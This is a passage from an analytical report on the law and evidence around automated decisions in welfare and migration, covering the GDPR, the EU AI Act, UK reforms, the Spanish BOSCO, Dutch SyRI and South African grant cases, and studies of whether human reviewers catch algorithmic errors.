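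AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, made a similar objection. The change would probably have mattered less for benefits and visas than for banks and employers, since public authorities mostly rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law, which the Commission left largely unchanged. But courts might have read the new wording as weaker than a prohibition.

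The member states' governments appear to have dropped the proposed changes to Article 22. A draft compromise in the Council, where they negotiate, removed them (EDRi, *Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council was still revising its position on the package in late May 2026 (Council of the EU, *Presidency revised compromise text on the Digital Omnibus*, 2026), and the European Parliament must also agree to any final text. Austria's data protection authority expected negotiations to take at least two to three years (Datenschutzbehörde, *DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25*, 2025). In October 2026, Rijo still described the original Article 22 as the law in force.

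The same package contained changes to the AI Act, which have become law. Lawmakers handled them separately because important deadlines fell in August 2026, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains.

### What the AI Act covers

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts the strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Having an official make the final decision does not remove a system from that class. In this respect the Act is closer to Canada's Directive than to Article 22.

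In public benefits, the list includes AI that authorities use to assess eligibility for essential assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. In migration, it covers tools that assess the risk a traveller poses, including the risk of irregular migration, tools that help officials examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, and tools that assess the reliability of an applicant's evidence.

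The AI Act applies only to systems that infer from data how to produce their output. It excludes programs that carry out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt divided an annual income by 26, so it would almost certainly fall outside the Act, despite the harm it did. The Dutch risk model is much more likely to be covered, because it learned its weights from past cases. Article 22 covers any automated processing of personal data, whether or not it uses AI.

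A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome. The Act gives four situations in which this exemption may apply: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a human has already completed, detects departures from earlier decision patterns, or does a preparatory task for an assessment. The supplier itself decides whether the exemption applies and must document its reasons.

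This exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate their characteristics or predict their behaviour. Such a system is always high-risk. A tool that estimates whether a visa applicant will overstay, or predicts whether a claimant is entitled to a benefit, therefore could not be exempted as merely preparatory.

It is harder to tell whether the exemption for preparatory tasks covers summaries. Suppose an EU country used a tool like the Home Office's to condense asylum interviews. Sorting and searching documents are typical preparatory tasks, and a supplier could argue that condensing a transcript is no different and evaluates nobody. But if the summary of a journalist's interview leaves out the police visit to her mother, it may change the outcome of her claim. To assess the exemption honestly, the supplier would have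 to consider such omissions, and should not assume that a summary is harmless because it contains no score.

A department might also argue that a model that chooses which benefit claims to check is not on the list, because it does not evaluate eligibility. The rule on profiling applies only to listed systems, so it would not settle the question. The argument looks weak for a model like the Dutch one, which estimated whether an application was incorrect. It would be more plausible for a program that looks for unusual patterns across many accounts and leaves everything else to investigators.

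### Oversight under Article 14

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

The authority that uses the system has its own duties under Articles 26 and 27. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must keep the system's logs, usually for at least six months, which is much better than the daily deletion of Chinook's records in Canada. If the system makes or helps make decisions about people, the authority must tell them that it is using the system. Public authorities must also register their use in an EU database, although migration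 and asylum entries go into a section closed to the public.

Before first using the system, a public authority must assess its effects on fundamental rights. The assessment must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how human oversight will work, and what the authority will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The authority must send the results to a regulator. The assessment could reveal unequal selection, such as far more checks on one nationality than on another, if the authority looks for it.

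These duties are more concrete than the word "solely" in Article 22, but the Act does not specify how much time an official needs for each file or how often she should be able to show that she disagreed. An authority could train its staff about automation bias and then give them two minutes per case. "Support" ought to include enough time, and a regulator could read it that way, but the text doesn't state this. Each country also decides how far its public bodies can be fined for breaking the Act.

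Changes to the AI Act postponed its rules for benefit and migration systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. National governments confirmed a compromise on the changes on 13 May 2026, as Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) says the changes took effect on 27 July. Systems already in use may have longer, because the original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older ones into line. Until the rules apply, a claimant in the EU who objects to a risk score has to rely mainly on the GDPR, discrimination law and her country's administrative law.

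### The United Kingdom's different rule

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced it on 5 February 2026 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR generally allow software alone to make significant decisions. As safeguards, the department must tell the person about the decision, let her put her case and contest it, and provide a human to intervene if she asks.

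Tighter limits remain where a decision relies on sensitive data. These limits matter here because disability benefits depend on health, and many asylum claims depend on religion, politics or sexuality. For other benefits, the change is smaller than it looks because the Social Security Act 1998 already allowed a computer to make benefit decisions as long as an official was responsible for running it.

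A decision counts as solely automated under the UK Act if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Whoever judges this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The definition is close to the one in the European guidelines, but in the EU a decision that is human in name only is unlawful unless an exception applies. In the UK, such a decision is usually lawful, and the department owes the person the safeguards. A British department that argues an official made the decision is therefore also arguing that the person has no right to those safeguards.

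HMRC's Child Benefit suspensions took place before the change. If HMRC repeated them under the new rules, Articles 22A to 22D would protect parents only if its staff's involvement was nominal rather than meaningful. HMRC would then have to explain what had happened and have a person reconsider it. But it could do both after stopping the payments, so an entitled family might still go a month without money.

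The ICO, the UK's information regulator, had already addressed nominal review in its guidance on AI and data protection, written under the old Article 22. Reviewers must weigh the recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have real influence on the result. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. The guidance goes further than the Austrian court did in 2025, because it covers what reviewers do as well as what the rules allow them to do. The Home Office could struggle to meet this standard for IPIC, because its officials have to give reasons only when they reject a recommendation.

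Article 22D also lets ministers change the test for meaningful human involvement by specifying in regulations which cases do or do not count. They could rule out sign-off by staff who lack the training to read the file, or approve a form of review that the ICO would reject. Parliament has to approve such regulations, but the government proposing them also runs the departments that would have to meet the test.

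## Spain and South Africa: learning how a decision was made and contesting it

European and British data protection law lets people contest some automated decisions, but it is hard to do so without knowing what went wrong. In Spain, a campaign group spent seven years trying to see the code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for cheaper electricity. In South Africa, people who were denied an emergency grant after automated checks of their bank accounts could appeal, but only using evidence they had already given the agency.

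A government can offer any one of four protections without the others. Public disclosure lets anyone examine how a system works. Through notice, a person learns that a system played a part in her case, and through an explanation, she learns how it led to her result. An appeal that admits new evidence lets her prove that the result was wrong.

### How BOSCO works and what Civio found

Spain's electricity subsidy takes 35 per cent off the energy charge for vulnerable households and 50 per cent for the poorest, at the rates given in the Supreme Court's BOSCO judgment (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia 1119/2025*, 2025). Many households qualify through low income, but others qualify whatever their income, including large families and people on the minimum state pension for retirement or permanent incapacity.

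People apply to an electricity company, which enters their details in BOSCO. The program checks them against government records and shows the company whether the applicant meets the requirements, but not why. Sometimes BOSCO can't complete the check. A lower court said that the applicant then has to supply documents and has not been refused. But the ministerial order quoted in the judgment requires the company to reject the application and pass on the reason BOSCO gives.

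Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, had built an online tool to help people check whether they qualified. In September 2018 it asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code. The ministry did not reply in time. Spain's transparency council ordered it to release everything except the code, and Civio received a description of the program's functions and a set of test cases. Civio told the courts that BOSCO had refused widows and had demanded a form of consent from large families that the law did not require. It wanted to check the code for other errors.

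The first court to hear the case thought the claims of errors were unfounded, because the two documents showed how the program worked. But a specification describes the program officials meant to build, and the finished one may differ. Suppose a widow qualifies because of her low income, although her type of pension doesn't qualify her automatically. A programmer could mistakenly make the program refuse anyone with the wrong type of pension before it checks their income. The specification might describe both ways to qualify correctly, but the code would show that the program never checks her income.

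### Security, copyright and the Supreme Court

The state argued that attackers could study the code for undiscovered weaknesses and use them to reach personal records, including those of disabled people and victims of gender violence. A government cybersecurity body agreed that disclosure makes any weakness more serious. The state also claimed copyright in the program. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) called intellectual property an excuse.

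The state also argued that Civio did not need the code. It said BOSCO was a tool within an ordinary administrative procedure, and a refused applicant could prove that she met the legal requirements without showing that the program had failed. The first court agreed, reasoning that an administrative body, not the program, issued the decision. Civio replied that the rules gave no official any part in deciding who was vulnerable. Civio seems to be right about this, since the company only enters the data and passes on the answer. Individual challenges would also not help entitled widows who believed the refusal and gave up.

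On 11 September 2025 the Tribunal Supremo ruled that Civio was entitled to BOSCO's code so that it could check whether the program followed the law. The court rejected Civio's most ambitious argument, that the code was in effect a regulation and so had no copyright. But it held that copyright and security are interests to weigh against the public's right to information, and do not automatically block access. The judges gave weight to the fact that BOSCO decided on social rights and returned only a yes or no. They added that designers can usually foresee and reduce security risks.

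The judgment recognises a principle of algorithmic transparency, under which public bodies must make the basic workings of such programs understandable. This may sometimes require releasing code, but the ruling does not make all government software public. A fraud model could be treated differently, because Spanish law also protects the state's inspection work and the government could argue that people would use the code to evade checks. Knowing how BOSCO tests income would do little to help an applicant cheat, because it doesn't change what she earns.

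### What code leaves out

BOSCO applies rules that people wrote, so a programmer can compare each rule with the regulations and test the program with invented applicants. A similar inspection would have exposed Robodebt's division of annual income by 26. But inspecting a program would not reveal mistakes in the records it uses. If a tax file still lists a son who has moved out, a correct program may count his wages and reject his mother's application.

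A trained model's code may show only how it combines its inputs. The weights it learned from past cases determine which applicants score highly. The Dutch benefits agency kept its model's weights on scorecards, and an outsider would have needed these as well as the code. Even the weights would not show whether officials had judged the past cases fairly, or whether the model made more mistakes about one group than another. To find out, researchers need results by group and an independent check of a sample of cases.

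Code also doesn't show how an official used a score. A court would need records of what she saw, such as the Chinook notes that Canada deletes every day, and perhaps records of how long she had the file open.

### SyRI and secrecy about fraud models

In February 2020 a court in The Hague considered SyRI, a less transparent system that linked Dutch government records on matters such as work, tax, housing and benefits, and flagged people for possible fraud. The government withheld the risk model and its indicators, arguing that fraudsters could adapt their behaviour if it disclosed them. It also had no duty to tell people that SyRI had flagged them.

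The court accepted that the state could use new technology against fraud. But it held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough. Officials had used it in so-called problem neighbourhoods, and the judges could not check whether it discriminated against poorer people or those with a migration background.

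The Dutch court treated the model's secrecy as a reason to stop the system, rather than ordering the government to publish the model, as the Spanish court did with BOSCO's code. This puts more pressure on a government than a disclosure request does, because a department that refuses to explain a system to the judges may lose the right to use it. But it does less for someone who wants to know why a system flagged her, since a court can strike down a law without telling anyone what their file contained.

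### What an explanation must contain

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* what a person can demand to know about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The customer asked the credit agency how it had reached its assessment.

The Court held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that the agency might tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

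In a benefits case, such an explanation might read: "We counted the wages of three adults. With two adults, your household would have qualified." The mother whose son had moved out could see the mistake at once. BOSCO's code would be much less useful to her, although it would help Civio find a fault affecting thousands of people.

An agency that claims trade secrecy has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not simply exclude trade secrets from the right of access. But the ruling concerned automated decisions as defined in Article 22, so a department could still answer that an official had made the decision. The claimant might need the withheld explanation to prove otherwise.

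Article 86 of the AI Act should make this easier. It gives a person the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision about her, and of the decision's main elements. The right applies even when an official signs the decision, as long as the decision was based on the system's output and has a legal or similarly serious effect that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

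A department might try to comply with Article 86 of the AI Act by saying that a risk score was "one factor". That gives the claimant nothing she could correct, so it shouldn't count as a meaningful explanation, but courts haven't yet decided how much detail the article requires. Other laws can restrict the right to an explanation. BOSCO, like Robodebt, would probably fall outside the Act. Claimants in benefits and migration cases probably can't rely on Article 86 until December 2027.

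### What public registers cover

In the AI Act's database of high-risk systems, entries for public benefits will be open to everyone and include summaries of the authority's assessments of the risks to people's rights and data. Only the European Commission and certain national authorities will be able to see the entries for migration, asylum and border control, which will leave out those summaries. So an asylum lawyer could not learn from the database which tools an immigration office uses. She would have to rely on the notice that the Act requires the office to give her client.

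The UK's official register has no closed section of this kind, but departments have been slow to add entries. The government made entries compulsory for its departments in 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 entries in January 2025. The Public Law Project's list had 55 tools that year, although the two lists overlap and cover somewhat different things.

The examples described earlier, two registered benefits tools and two unregistered asylum tools, are too few to estimate the official register's coverage. Counting how many of the tools on the Public Law Project's list have an official entry would be a better test. If 15 of the 55 did, for instance, the register would cover about 27 per cent of the list. Even that figure could overstate the register's overall coverage, because the charity may have learned of some tools from the register.

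The quality of the entries matters too. The advances model counts towards coverage even though its entry doesn't let outsiders check how it selects people. A claimant who finds the entry still won't know whether the model flagged her request.

### South Africa's automated grant checks

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults who could not support themselves during the Covid-19 pandemic. It later extended the grant and, in 2024, raised it from R350 to R370 a month. Regulations in April 2022 required people to apply online. The social security agency, SASSA, then checked applicants against government databases and bank records. The High Court of South Africa described these rules in *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development* (2025).

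The databases covered tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and the population register. SASSA could refuse people because their names appeared in one of them, even if they had since lost their job or finished their course. The bank check added up the money that had entered an applicant's account that month, and SASSA refused the grant if the total was over R624, whatever the money was for. When the database and bank checks disagreed, the bank result took priority.

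An applicant could appeal online within 90 days to an independent tribunal, but could not submit any evidence she had not given SASSA when she applied. The application form had no place for extra documents, so she could not have sent them earlier.

In a hypothetical case, a woman with no income receives R700 from her sister to buy medicine for their mother. The bank check counts this money as income, which puts her R76 over the limit.

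| What the state offers her | What she can learn or do |
|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Learn that the bank check counts every deposit |
| Notice | Learn that SASSA used the bank check in her case |
| An explanation | Learn that the R700 took her over the limit |
| An appeal on the old evidence | Ask the tribunal to look at the same R700 again |
| An appeal with new evidence | Show her sister's message and the pharmacy receipt |

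Even the last option helps only if the tribunal is allowed to disregard money meant for somebody else. If the law counts every deposit as income, she is still over the limit, even though the receipt proves that she was honest.

### How many people the checks excluded

Between March and April 2022, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. In *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026), legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes the drop in recipients to the digital process. That process can't be the only cause, because the same regulations also cut the income limit from R595 to R350. The government raised the limit to R624 later that year, after another lawsuit.

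The groups that brought the case cited a 2021 estimate that the checks wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35 per cent. The estimate was based on officials' reports that the unemployment data were more than a year old, and on how often people move in and out of work. Nobody had reviewed a sample of refusals to confirm it. It also predates the 2022 rules, so it shows that stale data could exclude millions but does not measure the error rate of the system the court examined.

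Estimates of how many people received the grant vary as well. The judgment gives a maximum of 10.5 million, while the Institute for Economic Justice's *Historic judgment in SRD grant court case* gives about 7.5 million. The government estimated that 18.3 million people had incomes below the limit, so by either figure several million of them did not receive the grant. Some may never have applied.

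### The High Court's reasons

Judge Leonard Twala ruled against the government on 23 January 2025. He agreed that a grant on this scale needs protection against fraud and mistaken payments, but said the safeguards must be reasonable. He found it unreasonable to require people to apply online, because many of the poorest South Africans lack a smartphone, an internet connection or the necessary skills. Government lawyers had suggested that people in rural areas could borrow a phone from their chief.

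The judge thought it absurd to expect applicants to keep the government's databases up to date. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, yet SASSA kept using them without finding out why a person's name appeared in them. He called the bank check a "blunt instrument", partly because some families share an account. The National Treasury had defended the check as the most reliable proof of income available, and argued that a wider appeal would correct its mistakes.

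By the time of the hearing, the government had conceded that appeals were too narrow and should allow new evidence and a complete rehearing. The judge did not think this was enough, since applicants would still go without money while they waited for the result of an appeal. That objection is right because the grant is meant to buy food, and a payment months later cannot replace missed meals. The people least able to apply online would also struggle to appeal online.

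He also narrowed the rule, holding that income means regular money from work or investments and that financial support means regular support that a person has a right to. The sister's R700 would be neither, so the woman would qualify without having to appeal. SASSA would have to stop counting such payments for everyone, which could help far more people than a better appeal process, but the bank check as it stood could not distinguish wages from gifts.

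The judge also objected to having officials settle disagreements between the bank and database checks, because the regulations gave them unfettered discretion and no proper method for doing so. The regulations also did not provide the reliable information that officials would need.

The judge's most serious finding was that the government kept the faulty checks to reduce the number of recipients. The budget partly supports this, since it covered far fewer people than the government thought were eligible. But the government also wanted to prevent fraud, which the judge accepted as a legitimate aim. His finding that the checks were unreasonable seems easier to defend on appeal, because it depends on how inaccurate they were and not on why officials kept them.

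### The appeal

Damons reports in *Govt ordered to redress social grants* that the court declared the online-only rule, the R624 limit and the value of the grant unconstitutional. Gaffley says the court also invalidated the regulations authorising the bank and database checks. Damons (2025) reports in *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant* that Twala gave the government permission to appeal in March 2025 because the case was complex and serious.

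In the version of his article published by allAfrica, Gaffley warns that a government victory could set a precedent for putting digital efficiency ahead of constitutional safeguards. Whether it did would depend on the appeal judges' reasons. They could disagree about the size of the grant, for instance, and still find the checks unlawful.

The Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case on 25 August 2026, and it is unclear whether the court has ruled. In South Africa an appeal normally suspends the order being appealed, so people refused because of a bank deposit may still be unable to send the tribunal a receipt.

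## Do human reviewers catch the errors of algorithms?

Officials who review software's output are supposed to catch mistakes before they harm claimants, whereas an appeal comes afterwards. Green (2021) observes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that governments around the world have made this review central to how they regulate algorithms. But officials can also overrule the software when it is right. Only a few studies have observed officials making real decisions, and most of the evidence comes from surveys, games and tests with people in other professions.

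### When review makes decisions worse

Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit. The algorithm is right with probability *a*. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly reverses a share *h* of its correct outputs. The accuracy after review is

*a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The first term counts the correct results she leaves alone, and the second counts the errors she corrects. If *a* is 0.9, *c* is 0.3 and *h* is 0.05, the algorithm gets 900 of every 1,000 cases right. The reviewer corrects 30 of the 100 errors but wrongly changes 45 correct results, so accuracy falls from 90 to 88.5 per cent.

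Review improves accuracy only if *c*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *c* is the share of the algorithm's errors that the reviewer corrects, *h* is the share of its correct results that she wrongly changes, and *a* is the algorithm's accuracy. If the algorithm is right 90 per cent of the time, *c* must be more than nine times *h*. In this example it is only six times *h*, so review lowers accuracy. The same reviewer would raise a worse algorithm's accuracy from 60 to 69 per cent, because she would have more errors to correct and fewer correct results to change.

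An accuracy rate counts all mistakes equally, but an office may consider some worse than others. If the 30 corrections all restored money to families who were entitled to it, and the 45 new errors all paid people who were not, review would still be worthwhile as long as a wrongful refusal was more than one and a half times as bad as a wrongful payment. An office can ensure that any new errors are wrongful payments by sending the reviewer only the refusals the software proposes, since the only change she can make is to approve them.

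Researchers need to know the right answer in each case to calculate *c* and *h*. In benefits and immigration they seldom do, so many studies measure how often reviewers follow the algorithm's advice rather than how often they catch its errors.

### Child-welfare staff and faulty scores

Some of the best evidence from a working public office comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county began showing staff on its child-welfare hotline a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which calls to investigate. If the program estimated a very high risk that a child would have to leave home, it marked the investigation as mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip it. The county later discovered that the program had miscalculated some of its inputs, often by reading a record as zero, and had shown staff some wrong scores.

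De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals and compared them with staff decisions. Staff often noticed when a score was too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the calls that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others. The investigations supported their judgement. More than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the other families investigated in that range.

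Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all calls marked as mandatory and 57 per cent of those marked that way by mistake, so they resisted some of the false labels. Some investigations of mislabelled calls may have been justified, since a correct score just below the threshold would still have indicated a high risk.

In this study, a faulty score is one that differs from what the model should have produced. A correctly calculated score could still be wrong about a family, so the results do not give values for *c* and *h*.

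Staff changed their decisions after the tool arrived, which suggests that they did not resist faulty scores simply by ignoring every score. Before the tool, they investigated 58 per cent of the calls that it would have marked as mandatory. Afterwards they investigated 71 per cent, while the overall investigation rate stayed at around 45 per cent. The displayed score may not explain all of that increase, because staff were about as likely to investigate these high-risk calls when the program wrongly showed a low score. Perhaps they learned from the tool which kinds of record to look for.

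De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why staff did well, though they could not test them. Staff knew what the caller had said and could open the original records, which were correct even when the program misread them. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Officials elsewhere lacked some of these advantages. HMRC's temporary staff, for instance, could not interpret payroll records. Even in Allegheny County, staff who started after 2016 may not have learned to judge a call without a score.

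Which errors officials catch may also depend on which mistakes their job leads them to fear. Hotline staff, who mostly caught scores that were too low, would have had good reason to worry about leaving a child in danger. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention research on Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that people had miscalculated. The judges tended to discount mistakenly high recommendations, but were more likely to accept mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

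### Dutch civil servants and a teacher's score

Three survey experiments in the Netherlands tested directly for automation bias, two among ordinary citizens and one among civil servants. Participants imagined they sat on a school board and had to choose which of three new teachers would not get a permanent contract. For each teacher they saw a short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her performance. The researchers told about half of them that an algorithm had produced the score and the rest that consultants had, and told everyone it was 95 per cent accurate. The teacher with the lowest score was never the one with the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide whether to trust the score or the evaluation.

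| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

In all three experiments, a large majority of participants rejected the score and dropped the teacher with the worst written evaluation. Chance could easily explain the small differences among citizens. Civil servants were clearly less willing to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants, but they took the survey only weeks after the Dutch cabinet had resigned over childcare benefits. A third of them mentioned that scandal when the survey asked for an example of a government algorithm. Among the civil servants who said they had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference was not statistically significant.

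These results are evidence that people don't automatically defer to a computer. They can't show that people catch its errors, because the imaginary case had no right answer. If the score was 95 per cent accurate, the many participants who rejected it may have been wrong. The task also made the conflict easy to see by putting the score and the evaluation side by side in a small table, whereas a caseworker may have to find the contrary evidence on page 30 of a file while other claimants wait.

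The second experiment also tested whether people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For some participants, the researchers gave the lowest-scoring teacher a common Moroccan surname. Among 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 per cent followed the score against her when she had the Moroccan surname, compared with 8.6 per cent when she had a typical Dutch name. This pattern did not clearly differ between scores from an algorithm and scores from consultants.

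The evidence for this effect is modest. It reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance only in a one-sided test, which counts differences only in the direction the researchers had predicted. Among the civil servants the pattern was reversed: they followed the score against 5 per cent of the teachers with a Moroccan name and 8.3 per cent of those with a Dutch one. The scandal may have made them more careful about discrimination, or they may have given the answer they thought a government-run survey panel wanted.

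Evidence from real courts is consistent with the second experiment. One study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite found that Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. But De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that the score used in Allegheny County had made racial disparities much better or worse. Selective use of advice therefore seems to be a real danger, though not in every office.

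### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people would resist an AI system that discriminates (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The experiment involved 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking, half in Germany and half in Italy. They played for real money, but their decisions about jobs and loans were hypothetical.

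The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. They earned more if they picked somebody who added quickly or repaid generously. Some decided alone. Others had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told those with advice which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

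The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, and they did not follow either very closely. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, little more than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Even so, the advice changed who got chosen. Without advice, professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians. Reviewers can therefore reject a great deal of advice and still pass on its bias, because small effects add up when they all favour the same group. If the advice changed only 5 of every 100 choices, always in a man's favour, 50 women would lose out in 1,000 choices, even if reviewers rejected the advice in many other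 cases.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that decision-makers overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences. But in their own comparison, the professionals' preferences affected their choices about equally with advice from either model and with no advice. The advice therefore neither gave them a new way to discriminate nor stopped them from acting on their existing preferences.

Most of the professionals would have earned more by always following the advice, whichever model they had. Their interventions lowered accuracy as measured by the formula. But the researchers had trained the models on the same 528 people and did not test them on anyone else, so the advice may have been better in this game than it would be with new applicants.

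In interviews with 13 of the participants, people put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software and complained that they never found out whether their choices had been right. Benefits staff often lack this feedback too. An official who clears a suspicious claim may never hear whether it was honest, so she can't learn from experience when to distrust the score.

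A University of Washington experiment on recruitment also used simulated AI advice, with different degrees of racial bias. Participants saw five candidates, four of them equally qualified, and chose three to interview. Their choices mirrored the bias in the advice, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Public officials may behave differently because they have to apply legal criteria and give reasons, but neither experiment tested that.

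### Explanations and citations

Explaining an algorithm to reviewers may not help them catch its errors. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even though they received an explanation of the algorithm and worked with it over several rounds.

Language models raise the problem in a new form because they can give fluent answers with references attached. There is still little evidence on officials who review such answers. The Home Office's pilot of asylum summaries could not show whether officials catch errors, because specialists removed the faulty summaries before officials used them. In the closest recent experiment, reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions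 about medical cases with and without a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with that help.

That is a large improvement, but the doctors also accepted a lot of bad advice. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer only 64.6 per cent of the time. Advice with a supporting citation was much more persuasive, whether or not it was correct.

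| | Advice without a citation | Advice with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor was wrong and accepted correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Doctor was right and resisted wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

Answers with and without citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole gap. If they do, adding citations produces 43 more correct answers per 100 cases in which the model could correct a doctor's mistake, and 57 fewer per 100 in which it could mislead a doctor who was right. Citations would then improve overall accuracy only if cases of the first kind outnumbered the second by more than about four to three. A good model would easily meet that condition, but the people whose cases fell into the second group would be worse off.

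The doctors' results are also relevant to the page references that some Home Office officials wanted in asylum summaries. A reference may reassure people who don't look it up, or who do and find a passage that doesn't quite support the claim. An official who has not yet read the transcript is in a weaker position than these doctors were, because she has no answer of her own to compare with the summary.

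A language model may also fail to point reviewers to the right documents. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) tested language models on files from a large Canadian child welfare agency. The models could help trace themes through a case, but could not correctly identify which caseworkers' notes contained information about the family's goals, especially in complicated cases. The study did not test the people who would review the models' output.

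### Poland's job centres

Poland used software to sort unemployed people from 2014 to 2019. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, a study of the tool, reports that the government presented it as a way to make assessments uniform across the country, after critics had complained that staff had too much discretion and favoured jobseekers with better skills. Clerks were supposed to be able to correct the software, even though it was meant to correct human judgement.

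A clerk interviewed the jobseeker at a computer and entered the answers. According to GISWatch, a digital rights publication, the program gave each piece of information between 0 and 8 points and used the total to assign a profile, which determined what help the person could apply for. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reports that the questions sounded open but had fixed answers. For example, the clerk had to choose the person's main obstacle to finding work from a list of 22. The program put 2 per cent of people in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely than others to be assigned the third profile, which reduced their chances of getting help.

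According to an unconfirmed figure, clerks changed fewer than 1 per cent of the profiles. A low rate does not prove that staff were rubber-stamping the results or that the results were good, because it counts both the errors staff correct and the correct results they make wrong. In each of the hypothetical offices below, staff override 10 of 1,000 results.

| Per 1,000 results | Software's errors | Errors corrected | Correct results spoiled | Errors left after review |
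|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, alert staff | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor software, passive staff | 300 | 10 | 0 | 290 |
| Good software, careless staff | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

A high rate, like that of the US supervisors who overrode a quarter of the detention tool's recommendations, is no easier to interpret.

There are independent reasons to doubt the Polish software. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the data about jobseekers were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied a model from psychological testing. The designers had also fitted the formula to assumptions made in advance rather than to the results of their analysis. High accuracy is therefore unlikely to explain why clerks left the profiles alone.

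Blind trust does not explain the low rate well either. AlgorithmWatch reports that in an official evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. These are the views of offices, not individual clerks, but they suggest that many staff accepted results they had little faith in. *How Context Matters*, a study of how Polish staff oversaw the program, argues that research has concentrated too much on the psychology of over-reliance. It found that policy, the organisation of the job centre, professional norms and the technology all affected what staff did.

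A clerk could also influence the profile without overriding it. If she thought a man needed training, she might choose the obstacle on the list that was more likely to get him a suitable profile. If the program then produced the result she wanted, the statistics would count her as having agreed with it. An override rate can't show whether clerks did this, because the clerk makes her choice before there is any result to override.

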